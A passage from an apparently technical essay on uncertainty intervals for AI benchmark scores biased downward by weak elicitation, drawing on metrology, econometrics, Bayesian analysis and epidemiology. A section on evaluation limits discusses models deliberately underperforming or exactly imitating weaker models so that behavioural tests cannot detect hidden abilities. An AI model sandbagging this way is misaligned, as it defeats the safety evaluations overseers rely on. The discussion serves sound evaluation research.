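With the uniform shortfall, the interval extends 14.7 points above the reading and 2.7 below it. It extends 8.7 points each way from the corrected value of 56, so correcting the reading removes all of the asymmetry. The only effect of Monte Carlo sampling is to shorten the interval from 56 ± 9.0 to 56 ± 8.7, which happens because a uniform distribution has no tails. In such a case, the method of Phillips and colleagues already gives an interval of the right shape.

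The half-normal shortfall skews the distribution of θ, which has a mode of 53.6, a median of 54.4 and a mean of 54.8. The equal-tailed interval extends 8.2 points below the mean and 10.2 above it. The distribution remains skewed after the correction, whichever value is used as the centre.

Its practical effect is modest, though. To one decimal place, the equal-tailed interval is as long as the corrected symmetric interval, at 18.4 points, but it sits one point higher. The correction had already moved the centre up by 4.8 points, so the final interval extends further above the reading than below it mostly because of the mean of the shortfall. The skewness of the shortfall adds about a fifth as much as the mean does.

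This distinction matters for reading clause G.5.3 of the GUM, which people might cite to support an asymmetric interval around an uncorrected score. In that clause JCGM discusses an input that "is distributed asymmetrically", meaning that deviations of one sign about its expected value are more probable than deviations of the other. The expected value already includes the correction. By this definition the uniform shortfall is not asymmetric, but the half-normal is, and θ has about a 53 percent chance of being below its mean. The clause therefore does not support putting an asymmetric interval around an uncorrected reading.

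G.5.3 does not require an asymmetric interval, since it offers the equal-tailed one only as an alternative. The clause does not mention the shortest interval, which comes from Supplement 1. In G.1.6, JCGM observes that people "rarely, if ever" combine whole distributions in practice, partly because the calculation is so complex. That objection was fair in the 1990s but has little force now that a laptop can do the sampling in seconds. JCGM's other objection, that the input distributions are themselves usually rough estimates, still holds.

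### When the interval extends only upwards

A one-sided error might seem to call for an interval that starts at the reading and extends only in the direction of the error. Random error prevents this. The probability that the true value is below the reading is

1/2 − arctan(σ/u)/π

which is 14.8 percent when σ is twice u. An equal-tailed 95 percent interval starts at or above the reading only if this probability is 2.5 percent or less, and that requires σ to be at least 12.7 times u. With σ = 6 the standard error would have to be under half a point, which takes about 11,200 questions instead of 278. Few benchmarks are that large. For ordinary ones, an interval that stops at the reading wrongly excludes some true values below it.

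In the limit of no random error, θ = x + B, and the three kinds of interval come apart:

- The shortest interval runs from the reading to 1.96σ above it, or 50 to 61.8.
- The equal-tailed interval is 50.2 to 63.4.
- The corrected symmetric interval is 47.7 to 61.9, and its first 2.3 points are impossible.

Only the shortest interval starts at the reading. The half-normal density is highest at zero and falls from there, so the narrowest interval containing 95 percent of the probability begins at zero. The equal-tailed interval leaves out the lowest 2.5 percent, so it excludes the reading, which is the most probable value. JCGM mentions the shortest interval because it contains the most probable value whenever the distribution has a single peak. An evaluator who thinks the elicitation may well have been perfect would find it very odd for an interval to exclude a shortfall of zero.

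With even a little random error, the shortest interval starts below the reading too. Its lower arm is about 1.05u for small u, shrinks steadily as the evaluators add questions, and disappears only in the limit.

When the shortfall is uniform and there is no random error, the shortest 95 percent interval is not unique. The density is flat from 50 to 62, so every interval of 11.4 points within that range contains 95 percent of the probability, including 50 to 61.4 and 50.6 to 62. JCGM rules out this case by requiring the density to rise strictly up to its peak and fall strictly after it, which makes the shortest interval unique. The half-normal meets this requirement because the peak may be at the edge of the range.

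### The microwave power meter

Supplement 1 contains a worked example of a one-sided quantity, from the calibration of microwave power meters. A meter reflects a fraction of the incoming power and absorbs the rest. An engineer compares it with a standard meter that is assumed to reflect nothing, and the quantity of interest is the fraction lost,

δY = X₁² + X₂²

where X₁ and X₂ are the real and imaginary parts of the meter's reflection coefficient. A sum of squares cannot be negative. In the first case that JCGM works through, both parts have a best estimate of zero and a standard uncertainty of 0.005, with normal distributions.

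The ordinary method uses the slope of the formula at the best estimates. When those estimates are zero, the slope is also zero, so the method gives a standard uncertainty of zero and an interval of zero length. Adding higher-order terms raises the standard uncertainty to 50 (in units of 10⁻⁶), but the estimate is still zero and the 95 percent interval is −98 to 98. Half of the probability is then on negative losses, which are impossible because the meter cannot absorb more power than reaches it.

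The actual distribution of δY is exponential, with a mean and standard deviation of 50. The GUM's tilted axis gives the same distribution when the axis can lean in any direction. The shortest interval is 0 to 150, since an exponential variable exceeds three times its mean about 5 percent of the time. A million Monte Carlo draws reproduce this. The equal-tailed interval would be roughly 1 to 184, which is 22 percent longer, so the choice of interval matters much more here than it did for the test score.

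The interval −98 to 98 differs so much from 0 to 150 because it is symmetric and because its estimate of zero omits the expected loss. Correcting only the estimate gives 50 ± 98, or −48 to 148. A quarter of this interval's length still covers impossible values, but its upper end is nearly right and it contains 94.8 percent of the probability. As with the test score, most of the improvement comes from correcting the mean.

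JCGM repeats the calculation for meters with larger reflections. The table gives the 95 percent intervals for δY, in units of 10⁻⁶.

| Best estimate of X₁ | Ordinary method, first order | Ordinary method, higher order | Monte Carlo, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | −98 to 98 | 0 to 150 |
| 0.010 | −96 to 296 | −119 to 319 | 0 to 367 |
| 0.050 | 1,520 to 3,480 | 1,515 to 3,485 | 1,590 to 3,543 |

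The method matters less as the estimate moves further from zero. In the second case the ordinary intervals are too low by about 70 percent of a standard uncertainty, and in the third by about 10 percent. JCGM points out that an estimate of zero is not unusual, because engineers want well-matched meters. It also describes how someone could miss the fault by testing uncertainty software on meters with large reflections, where nothing looks wrong, and then using it on well-matched meters, where its intervals are badly off.

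### Reporting the result

According to JCGM, a user of Supplement 1 would typically report the estimate, its standard uncertainty, the coverage probability, the interval's endpoints, and any other relevant information, such as whether the interval is equal-tailed or shortest. For the test score, the user would report an estimate of 54.8, a standard uncertainty of 4.7, and an equal-tailed 95 percent interval from 46.6 to 65.0.

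The estimate in this list is the mean of the distribution, so it already includes the correction. The list omits the reading of 50, but an evaluator should add it because other people can check it. The compact notation 50 +15.0/−3.4 is a poor substitute for the full list because it presents 50 as the best value, and someone who averages several such results will probably average the stated values and ignore the unequal uncertainties. *Asymmetric Uncertainties* (D'Agostini, 2004) makes a similar complaint about physics, arguing that any value published with unequal errors is biased compared with the value that all the available information would give.

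An interval with unequal arms also doesn't give the next user a standard uncertainty. If the distribution is normal, the user can divide the plus-or-minus figure by 1.96, but no such factor exists for a skewed distribution, and averaging the two arms first is only a guess. This is a long-standing problem in physics. Brazzale (2026), in *Asymmetric errors*, notes that particle physics has many results with different positive and negative errors and no consistent procedure for handling them, and offers software to do so.

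When a laboratory certifies the purity of a gas, an impurity may make up only a few hundred billionths of it, with an uncertainty nearly as large as the value, so a symmetric interval would include negative amounts. *Revision of ISO 19229 to support the certification of calibration gases* (van der Veen and Nieuwenkamp, 2019) explains how the second edition of this international standard handles such results. A result counts as close to zero if it is no more than four standard uncertainties above zero. If the interval is asymmetric, the laboratory must report both ends, the estimate and the standard uncertainty. Customers can use the ends to check whether the gas meets a limit, and the estimate and standard uncertainty for further calculations.

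The standard finds the ends of the interval by fitting a beta distribution to the mean and standard uncertainty from the GUM's ordinary formulas, not by Monte Carlo sampling. Van der Veen and Nieuwenkamp say that most practitioners in the field rely on those formulas, so the standard lets them keep using them. A beta distribution is confined to the range from 0 to 1, as a fraction must be. For an impurity of 300 billionths with a standard uncertainty of 240, the normal interval is −170 to 770 and the equal-tailed beta interval is 23 to 920. If the standard uncertainty is only 30, the intervals are 241 to 359 and 244 to 362, a difference too small to matter in practice.

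This shortcut could also be applied to test scores, which are fractions too, but it addresses a different problem. The skewness in the gas example comes from a boundary on the true value, which the beta distribution includes, while the skewness in the test-score example comes from the shortfall, which cannot be seen from a mean and a standard deviation. A beta distribution fitted to 54.8 and 4.7 gives an interval of about 45.5 to 63.9, almost the same as the corrected symmetric one. For a score near 100, where the cap matters, the fit would at least exclude impossible values. Van der Veen and Nieuwenkamp justified the beta distribution by comparing it with the normal distribution that laboratories would otherwise have used, and did not try to prove that either one describes the impurity correctly.

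An evaluator who reports a Monte Carlo interval for a test score should include σ under "other relevant information". The equal-tailed interval is 45.7 to 59.5 with σ = 3 and 47.2 to 71.3 with σ = 9. This change in σ raises the upper end by about twelve points, from just below the threshold of 60 to well above it. Replacing the corrected symmetric interval with the equal-tailed one moved the upper end by only one point. Readers who know σ and u can at least substitute their own σ in 50 + 2.24√(u² + σ²) and check whether the upper end exceeds the threshold.

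## Bounds that assume no distribution for the bias

The upper end of the Monte Carlo interval depends heavily on σ, which the measurer cannot estimate by repeating the test. Some metrologists conclude that the measurer should not assign a probability distribution to an unknown constant error and should state only the limits that contain it.

### The case against a distribution

*Two Theories of Experimental Error* (Colclough, 1987) defends at length the view that bias should be bounded without assuming a distribution for it. Colclough, of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, was responding to recommendations to treat every uncertainty as a standard deviation. Those recommendations later became the basis of the GUM.

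Probability can describe how often something happens, but a bias shared by everyone who follows the same experimental procedure has only one value, so there are no frequencies to measure. Probability can also describe a degree of belief, which Colclough accepts as a starting point where later data will correct it. But repeating a biased procedure never corrects a belief about its bias, so an evaluator who starts with σ = 3 and one who starts with σ = 9 will still disagree after a million questions.

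Colclough allows distributions for some errors usually called systematic. A barometer's zero error stays constant for its owner, but if the owner picked the barometer at random from a production run, the zero errors across that run form a real frequency distribution. The GUM's defenders can reply that they never promised objectivity, since Type B evaluations are openly based on degree of belief. This reply answers the charge of confusion, but it doesn't help the two evaluators agree.

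Colclough's own procedure considers the two worst cases. If the shortfall were 0, random error alone would give 50 ± 5.9, so the interval starts at 44.1. If it were 12, random error would give 62 ± 5.9, so the interval ends at 67.9. Grabe (2001), in *On measurement uncertainties derived from "Metrological Statistics"*, gets practically the same interval by moving the reading to the middle of the limits, 56, and adding the remaining worst case of 6 points to the 5.9 points of random error. Grabe attaches no probability to the result because it mixes a statistical component with a non-statistical one. Colclough claims that at least 95 percent of repeated measurements would fall within these distances of the true value, but not that 5 percent would fall outside them.

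### A shorter interval for the same band

Economists faced the same problem in surveys with missing answers. Suppose 12 percent of the runs in an AI test crash and the evaluators count them as failures. The score without crashes could be anywhere from the measured score to 12 points above it, depending on how the crashed runs would have ended. Adding questions would let the evaluators estimate the two ends of this range more precisely, but it wouldn't show where the true value lies between them. Economists call such a quantity partially identified.

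Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, noticed that the true value can be close to at most one end of a wide band. Suppose the shortfall really is 12. An interval that ends at x + 12 + 1.645u then misses the true value on the high side only if random error pulls the reading down by more than 1.645u, which happens 5 percent of the time. Missing it at the other end would take a random error of almost 17 points in the opposite direction, more than five standard uncertainties. The entire 5 percent risk can therefore go to one end. Nobody knows which end the true value is near, so the interval uses 1.645 at both:

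50 − 1.645 × 3 = 45.1 and 62 + 1.645 × 3 = 66.9

This is a confidence interval. For any fixed shortfall between 0 and 12, the procedure captures the true value in at least 95 percent of repetitions, but it does not assign the true value a probability. Colclough's longer interval gives a stronger guarantee, since it captures the whole band 95 percent of the time. According to Imbens and Manski, the choice between the two guarantees depends on the application. A threshold decision concerns the true value, not the band, so the shorter interval is enough.

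The factor 1.645 fails for narrow bands. As the width shrinks to zero, both ends come close to the true value, the two 5 percent risks add up, and coverage falls to 90 percent. The interval would also be shorter for a reading with a slight unknown bias than for one with no bias, which is absurd. Imbens and Manski therefore use a factor k that depends on the cap C and solves

Φ(k + C/u) − Φ(−k) = 0.95

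With u = 3, k is 1.96 for a cap of zero, 1.77 for 1.5 points and 1.68 for 3 points. By 6 points it is practically 1.645. (Colclough kept the factor at 1.96 for all widths to avoid a jump at zero, which this equation achieves without the extra length.)

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, later found that Imbens and Manski's most general result needs an unusually precise estimate of the band's width. This requirement matters when the width is estimated from data, but in the running example the width is 12 by assumption.

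The interval is 21.9 points long, about a quarter longer than the equal-tailed one that treats all shortfalls from 0 to 12 as equally probable. Quadrupling the number of questions would shorten it to 47.5–64.5, but the upper end would stay at or above 62 however many questions were added.

### What knowing the sign is worth

Armstrong and Kolesár (2015), in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models*, develop confidence intervals for estimates whose bias has a known maximum size. If the bias could be up to 12 points in either direction, the crude approach would add 12 to the usual 5.9 and report 50 ± 17.9. This is wider than necessary because the bias cannot go both ways at once. Their interval is

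estimate ± cv(t) × u, with t = maximum bias/u

where cv(t) is the value that the absolute size of a normal variable with mean t and standard deviation 1 stays below 95 percent of the time. For t = 0 it is 1.96. For t = 4 it is 5.645, which gives 50 ± 16.9, or 33.1 to 66.9.

An evaluator who knows that the bias is a shortfall can first add 6 to the reading. The remaining bias is then at most 6 points in either direction, so t = 2, cv(t) = 3.645, and the interval is 56 ± 10.9. This is exactly Imbens and Manski's interval, because substituting k = cv(t) − t turns one equation into the other.

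| What the evaluator assumes about the bias | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|
| At most 12 points, either direction | 33.1 to 66.9 |
| A shortfall of 0 to 12 points | 45.1 to 66.9 |
| A shortfall of any size | 45.1 upwards |

Knowing the sign of the bias makes the interval 35 percent shorter by raising the lower end, while the upper end stays at 66.9. Armstrong and Kolesár (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis using Approximate Moment Condition Models*, likewise note that knowing the direction of a standard economic estimator's bias helps with a one-sided limit in only one direction. For a shortfall, knowing the sign helps in the wrong direction for anyone asking whether the true value is above 60.

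Knowing the sign of a nuisance effect helps more when the data also provide an estimate of the effect. In *Short and Simple Confidence Intervals* (2021), the nuisance effects are the coefficients on control variables in a regression, which the researcher can estimate. Knowing their signs can shorten confidence intervals by more than 30 percent at realistic correlations. A single test with a single prompt provides no estimate of its own shortfall, so knowing the sign helps less there.

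### Where the cap comes from

The interval from 45.1 to 66.9 doesn't require σ, but it does require the cap of 12. In the example of the crashed runs, that cap follows from arithmetic. For a clumsy prompt, the only cap that follows from logic is the maximum score of 100, so the interval becomes 45.1 to 100. Colclough concedes that the largest possible limits are often absurdly wide, and that choosing plausible ones takes subjective judgement.

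An evaluator who sets the cap at 12 because larger shortfalls seem very unlikely is making a probability judgement without stating it. Under the cap, a shortfall of 12.1 is impossible, but 11 is not assumed to be less likely than 1. The half-normal at least allows for shortfalls beyond 12. If the evaluator is only 95 percent sure of the cap, the interval's guaranteed coverage drops from 95 percent to about 0.95 × 0.95, or 90 percent.

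Armstrong and Kolesár show that specification tests, which check a model's assumptions against the data, can give a lower bound on the size of a bias but no upper bound. If a better prompt raises the score from 50 to 58, the original shortfall was at least about 8 points, give or take random error, but it may have been 30.

They advise showing the interval for a range of caps, or reporting the smallest cap at which a conclusion fails. For the test score, the upper end is 50 + C + 4.9, where C is the cap, so the conclusion that the true score is below 60 fails once C exceeds about 5 points. Publishing this threshold is useful, and more honest than publishing a single interval based on a cap of 12. The reader must still decide whether a shortfall of more than 5 points is plausible, a judgment that an assumed distribution would have built into the interval, accurately or not.

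### A lower limit and nothing above it

People who see no basis for any cap report only the last row of the table. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues for this position. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do so, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not draw the ability out, and they have no principled way to know whether their elicitation was the best possible. More fine-tuning, better scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its attempts) or a new way of interacting with the model might turn the failure into a success. In the paper's main example, new scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a set of software exploitation tasks from 5 percent to 71 percent, and to 100 percent with repeated attempts, so a cap of 12 points would have been far too low.

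Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reaches the same conclusion from the limits of what the evaluator can perceive. The theory describes each agent, whether a model or a judge, by a partition of the inputs into cells, where each cell contains inputs the agent cannot tell apart. Its only axiom is that an agent's reply depends on the input only through what the agent perceives, so the agent must reply identically to every input in a cell.

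Mahran illustrates the consequences with a judge that reads only the final answer of a worked solution. The judge sends a solution and accepts any reply with the same final answer.

- One model reads both the reasoning and the answer. It can ignore what it knows about the reasoning and reply exactly as a model that reads only answers would. The judge cannot tell the two apart.
- Another model mistakes every 8 for a 3. It has to give the same reply to both, so it gets one of them wrong, and the judge notices.

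A model's extra ability can stay hidden, but if it misses a distinction the judge draws, the judge can detect this by testing both inputs. Passing therefore proves that the model draws at least the judge's distinctions, but does not limit what else it can distinguish. Mahran also proves that a model can copy the behaviour of any agent whose distinctions it shares, and no behavioural test can expose the copy if it is exact.

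This goes further than Barnett and Thiergart's argument, because more prompting does not shrink the shortfall at all when a model exactly imitates a weaker one. Their worry that evaluators have not tried hard enough suggests that more effort would shrink it.

The proofs need strong assumptions. Replies are deterministic and the model keeps no memory from one question to the next, although a random seed can count as part of the input. The floor holds only if the judge tests both members of every pair that the model might confuse, which Mahran admits is infeasible. If replies are random and the judge tries each input only once, a model could pass on a confused pair by luck, with a probability of up to a quarter. The imitation result shows only that a suitable set of replies exists. A real model would have to compute those replies, have information about its target's behavior, and be disposed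 to copy it.

The theorems also concern the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for solving a task. A program that only copies its input back passes the judge's test. So the theory doesn't convert a score of 50 percent into a lower or upper bound in percentage points. The result doesn't cover fine-tuning a model or adding noise to its weights, because both change the model. Both have exposed hidden abilities in experiments that Mahran discusses.

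The remaining claim is that a safety argument based only on behaviour must assume that the model is cooperating. In the running example, a score of 50 is logically compatible with a true value of 95 if the model may be giving wrong answers on purpose. Mahran's theory contains no probabilities, so it doesn't make 95 as credible as 55. Someone with good evidence that a particular model was trying its best could reasonably consider a shortfall of 45 points very unlikely.

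### Deciding without an upper figure

A lower limit can show that a model exceeds the threshold, but not that it doesn't. With u = 3, a reading above about 65 would put the lower limit above the threshold of 60. Even a reading of 5 percent would not rule out a true value above 60, because there is no upper limit.

Barnett and Thiergart accept this consequence. They think evaluations can show the latest point at which developers must act, but should not be the main way of establishing that a system is safe. This position is coherent as long as something other than the test decides when a model may go without extra safeguards. But a developer who releases a model because it scored 50 has relied on an upper bound. The decision makes sense only if a shortfall of more than 10 points is unlikely enough, and a developer who states neither a cap nor a distribution hides that assumption from anyone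 who wants to check it.

Barnett and Thiergart also offer a way to make the upper figure easier to defend. For misuse, evaluators need to know only what human attackers could get out of the model, which may be less than its full potential. θ then becomes the score under the best elicitation available to an attacker, rather than the score under full elicitation. Evaluators can then compare their own resources with the attackers'. If evaluators can fine-tune the model, or test a version without safety training, and attackers can do neither, the remaining shortfall may be small or zero.

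The argument is strongest when the attackers are amateurs. A state with its own experts may be better at elicitation than the evaluators, and if the model's weights are public or stolen, attackers have much the same access as the evaluators. The argument also doesn't cover a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human managed to elicit.

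## What a Bayesian posterior adds, and where the bias distribution comes from

Bayesian analysis lets the evaluator formally include reasons for thinking a large shortfall improbable. The evaluator states a prior distribution for each unknown before seeing the reading, and Bayes' theorem combines these priors with the reading into a posterior distribution. The evaluator can base the priors on evidence that the Monte Carlo calculation leaves out, such as earlier knowledge of the model's ability, but that evidence has to come from outside the test.

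### One score, two unknowns

The reading depends on θ and B only through their difference. A true value of 50 with no shortfall, 55 with a shortfall of 5, and 70 with a shortfall of 20 all predict readings around 50 equally well. Asking more questions gives a more precise estimate of θ − B but doesn't help distinguish between these pairs.

Statisticians call this an identification problem. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, states it formally by separating the part of the unknowns that affects the data from the part that does not. For the test score, let μ = θ − B, the average reading over endless repetitions of the same test. The data depend only on μ, so the test does not change the distribution of B for a given μ. Infinitely many questions would reveal μ exactly, but θ = μ + B would still be uncertain.

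The same problem arises when officials count cases of a disease and miss some. If λ is the true rate and p is the share of cases that reach the records, the recorded counts depend only on the product λp. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) points out that p = 1, meaning no under-reporting, is always a valid solution unless the analyst adds assumptions. The counterpart for a test score is B = 0, meaning the prompt was perfect, and repeating the test with the same prompt can never rule this out.

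### A flat prior gives back the Monte Carlo interval

Suppose the evaluator considers all true values equally credible beforehand (a flat prior) and independently gives B the half-normal distribution with σ = 6. Bayes' theorem multiplies the priors by the probability of the reading:

p(θ, B | x) ∝ φ((x − θ + B)/u) · p(B)

Integrating over θ shows what the reading reveals about B. For each value of B, the first factor is a normal curve in θ, centred on x + B. Moving the centre does not change the area under the curve, so the integral is the same for every B, and

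p(B | x) = p(B)

The reading does not change the distribution of the shortfall B. Given B, θ is normal with mean x + B and standard deviation u. Drawing B from its prior and then θ from this normal distribution is exactly the Monte Carlo procedure of Supplement 1. The one-sided 95 percent upper limit is still 63.1, and the exceedance probability, the chance that θ is above 60, is 2 × (1 − Φ(10/6.71)) = 13.6 percent.

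Physicists have long used the same integral. D'Agostini and Raso (2000), in *Uncertainties due to imperfect knowledge of systematic effects*, write the distribution of a true value as an average over all possible offsets, weighted by how credible each one is. If the offset is normally distributed around zero, the result is a normal distribution with variance u² + σ², so the usual rule of adding uncertainties in quadrature follows from these conditions.

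Even when a flat-prior posterior gives the same numbers, it settles what they mean. Cox and O'Hagan (2022), in *Meaningful expression of uncertainty in measurement*, object that the GUM combines two incompatible kinds of standard deviation. One kind, such as u = 3 in the running example, describes how an estimate would vary over imagined repetitions. The other, such as σ = 6, describes a metrologist's judgement about a fixed quantity. Cox and O'Hagan find the GUM's justifications for combining them contradictory, and argue that the calculation makes sense only if both numbers express degrees of belief, as they do in a posterior.

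### When outside evidence changes the answer

Now suppose that more thorough tests of the same model on related tasks lead the evaluator to expect a true value of about 55, give or take 5. The prior on θ is then normal with mean 55 and standard deviation 5. (Both figures are illustrative.)

After averaging over B, the support that the reading gives to each value of θ is the skew-normal curve centred on 50, with ω² = 45 and λ = 2. Multiplying it by the prior gives

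p(θ | x) ∝ φ((θ − 55)/5) · φ((θ − 50)/6.71) · Φ(2(θ − 50)/6.71)

The first two factors are normal curves, and their product is also a normal curve. Its inverse variance is 1/25 + 1/45 = 0.0622, so its standard deviation is 4.01. Its mean is (55/25 + 50/45)/0.0622 = 53.2. The third factor is the one that suppresses values below the reading. Its average over the normal curve is

Φ(2 × 3.21/√(45 + 4 × 16.07)) = Φ(0.615) = 0.731

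and dividing by 0.731 makes the total probability one. The figures for a decision follow quickly, because above 60 the suppressing factor is practically one:

- Exceedance probability: 60 is 1.69 standard deviations above 53.2, which leaves a normal tail of 4.5 percent. Dividing by 0.731 gives 6.2 percent.
- One-sided 95 percent upper limit: the normal tail must be 0.05 × 0.731 = 3.65 percent, which corresponds to 1.79 standard deviations. The limit is 53.2 + 1.79 × 4.01 = 60.4.

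The easiest way to find the posterior mean of the true value is to find the expected shortfall, B, first. For a given B, the reading is normal around 55 − B with variance 25 + 9 = 34. Multiplying that curve by the half-normal prior gives a normal distribution for B with mean 2.57 and standard deviation 4.18, cut off at zero. The mean after the cutoff is 4.46, so the reading has lowered the expected shortfall slightly, from 4.79. For a given B, the expected true value is a weighted average of 50 + B and 55, with weights of 25/34 and 9/34. Substituting 4.46 for B gives a posterior mean of 54.6.

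The posterior mean is almost the same as with the flat prior (54.8), but the exceedance probability is less than half as large. The prior alone gives a 15.9 percent chance of a true value above 60, and the reading alone gives 13.6 percent. Together they give 6.2 percent because both point to values around 55, and a true value above 60 would be in the upper tail of both.

The conclusion depends heavily on the prior. If the evaluator had expected 65 rather than 55, still give or take 5, the same reading would give an expected shortfall of 8.0 points and an exceedance probability of 48 percent. The low score would then be mostly evidence of bad elicitation. The test cannot show which prior is right, so the prior on θ needs as much justification as σ does. The prior also has to describe scores under full elicitation. An evaluator who bases it on published scores of similar models, tested with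 equally clumsy prompts, builds the same shortfall into the prior and then treats that prior as independent evidence.

An informative prior does not remove the identification problem either. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that in some models a prior can identify a parameter that the data alone could not, but the test score is not such a case. Even with infinitely many questions, the posterior standard deviation of θ falls only from 3.39 to 2.88 points.

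### Readings that do limit the shortfall

A score near the top of the scale is an exception because the flat prior ends at 100. The true value cannot exceed that limit, so a reading of 95 makes a shortfall of 10 points improbable, whatever the evaluator thought of the prompt. With a prior flat from 0 to 100, and u kept at 3 for simplicity, the expected shortfall drops from 4.79 to 2.8 points. The Monte Carlo procedure would still draw shortfalls of 10 or 15 points as often as before.

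Gustafson and McCandless (2010), in *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*, compare Monte Carlo sampling with full Bayesian analysis on a study of coffee drinking and pancreatic cancer from around 1980. They first allow for an unmeasured factor that might affect both coffee drinking and cancer. The data contain little information about such a factor, and the two methods nearly agree. The 95 percent interval for the odds ratio is 1.64 to 4.59 by Monte Carlo sampling and 1.69 to 4.79 by full Bayesian analysis.

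They then allow for wrong answers about coffee. The share of people who report drinking it cannot be higher than the sensitivity (the share of true drinkers who report it), unless non-drinkers report it even more often. Most participants reported drinking coffee, so low sensitivities were improbable and the posterior for the sensitivity was much narrower than its prior. Gustafson and McCandless conclude that Monte Carlo sampling is unsuitable in such a case because it has no step where the data can change the bias distribution. This limitation makes no practical difference for a reading of 50 on a scale that ends at 100.

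### Scale matters more than shape

The reading does not correct the choice of σ, so the table shows how the upper limit and the exceedance probability change with it. The table covers three values of σ, first with the flat prior on θ and then with the normal prior (mean 55, standard deviation 5).

| Half-normal σ | Upper limit, flat prior | θ above 60, flat prior | Upper limit, normal prior | θ above 60, normal prior |
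|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58.3 | 1.8% | 58.0 | 1.1% |
| 6 | 63.1 | 13.6% | 60.4 | 6.2% |
| 12 | 74.2 | 42% | 62.5 | 14% |

With the flat prior, quadrupling σ multiplies the exceedance probability by more than twenty. The upper limit passes 60 when σ is about 4.1. Information about θ makes these results much less sensitive to σ, especially when σ is large, because the half-normal is then so spread out that the posterior depends mostly on the prior on θ.

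The shape of the distribution has a smaller effect. The uniform shortfall from 0 to 12 gives an exceedance probability of 20.4 percent, against 13.6 percent for the half-normal with σ = 6, but its mean is also larger. The next table separates the effect of the shape from that of the mean, using the flat prior on θ throughout.

| Distribution of the shortfall | Mean | Upper limit | θ above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
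| Uniform, 0 to 12 | 6 | 63.5 | 20.4% |
| Half-normal, σ = 7.5 | 6 | 65.9 | 21.7% |
| Uniform, 0 to 9.6 | 4.79 | 61.5 | 10.4% |
| Half-normal, σ = 6 | 4.79 | 63.1 | 13.6% |
| Exponential | 4.79 | 65.3 | 15.1% |

Uniform and half-normal distributions with the same mean give nearly the same exceedance probability when that mean is 6, and differ by about three percentage points when it is 4.79. The gap between 13.6 and 20.4 percent therefore comes mostly from the difference in means. Shape matters more for the upper limit, which depends on the tail.

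D'Agostini and Raso claim that neither the model nor its standard deviation matters much as long as no non-normal component dominates, but here the shortfall is non-normal and does dominate. Gustafson and McCandless likewise found no noticeable change when they replaced uniform distributions with normal ones of the same 95 percent range. But in their example the bias barely widened the interval (1.66 to 4.55 without it), so the shape of its distribution could have had little effect.

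### Maximum entropy and expert judgement

JCGM lets users of Supplement 1 choose input distributions by Bayes' theorem, maximum entropy, or scientific judgement based on historical data, calibrations and expert opinion. It asks them to record the reason for their choice, and holds the metrologist who formulates the model responsible for the result.

Maximum entropy derives a distribution from known facts, such as the exponential distribution for a non-negative quantity with a known mean. It assumes that those facts are exactly right and that nothing else is relevant. JCGM offers a distribution for inexact limits, flat in the middle with sloping sides, but it fixes the midpoint and moves both limits, which would allow negative values for a shortfall. An evaluator can instead keep the lower limit at zero and let the cap be anywhere from 8 to 16 with equal probability. The exceedance probability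 is then 20.8 percent, compared with 20.4 percent for a cap of exactly 12, so uncertainty about the cap matters little here as long as its centre is right.

Expert judgement can supply the centre. D'Agostini and Raso recommend thinking in terms of a coherent bet, which means stating odds at which one would accept either side. For a one-sided error, it is enough to ask the expert which shortfall has a 50 percent chance of being exceeded and which has a 5 percent chance. The ratio of the second answer to the first indicates the shape of the distribution. It is 1.9 for a uniform distribution starting at zero, 2.9 for a half-normal and 4.3 for an exponential. An expert who answers 4 and 12 has roughly described a half-normal with σ = 6. This assumes that the expert has seen enough cases to have calibrated opinions, which is doubtful for prompts that nobody has tried.

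D'Agostini and Raso think it is bad practice to overstate such uncertainties deliberately, even out of caution. They answer those who refuse to assign a distribution with "beliefs in, beliefs out; nothing in, nothing out". This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a probability for θ, but Colclough did not want one and accepted bounds instead.

An expert may also think that the elicitation quite possibly caused no shortfall. A half-normal prior represents this belief poorly because it gives no probability to a shortfall of exactly zero. Gustafson studies priors that put some weight on an assumption that might be exactly true. The motivating example is an HIV survey of 787 people in which 36 results are missing, and the people with missing results may or may not resemble the rest. In simulations of this kind of problem, putting half the prior weight on the assumption that they do resemble the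 rest reduced the typical error by 16 percent when the assumption was true about half the time, and raised it by 12 percent when the assumption was never true.

For the test score, an evaluator could give a probability of one half to B = 0 and one half to the half-normal. With the flat prior on θ, the reading doesn't change these weights, and the exceedance probability is halved to 6.8 percent. With the normal prior, the reading raises the probability of a shortfall from 50 to 55 percent, because a score of 50 is a little low for a model expected to score 55. An evaluator who adds this spike at zero should be able to explain why perfect elicitation is a real possibility, since the spike changes the result as much as a substantial reduction in σ would.

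### Counting infections in the spring of 2020

Epidemiologists call the Monte Carlo version of this approach probabilistic bias analysis. The analyst assigns distributions to the parameters that govern a bias, samples from them, and corrects the data once for each sample. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, a review of software for such analyses, notes that researchers usually take the distributions from external sources such as validation studies.

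Wu, Mertens and colleagues (2020), in *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States*, applied it to an almost entirely one-sided error, the undercounting of infections. By 18 April 2020 the United States had confirmed 721,245 cases of COVID-19. Laboratories had tested few people without serious symptoms, and some infected people who were tested got false negatives. The paper assumed that only about one in ten thousand uninfected people tested would get a false positive, so the count could hardly be too high.

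Wu and colleagues gave distributions to seven quantities, including the share of untested people with moderate or severe symptoms, the rates at which untested people would test positive, and the sensitivity of the test. They drew 10,000 sets of values. For each set and each state, they calculated the infections among untested people, added the confirmed cases and corrected the sum for test errors. The national estimate was 6,454,951 infections, with a 95 percent interval from 2,240,740 to 14,856,756. The interval extends about twice as far above the estimate as below it, and its lower end is three times the confirmed count.

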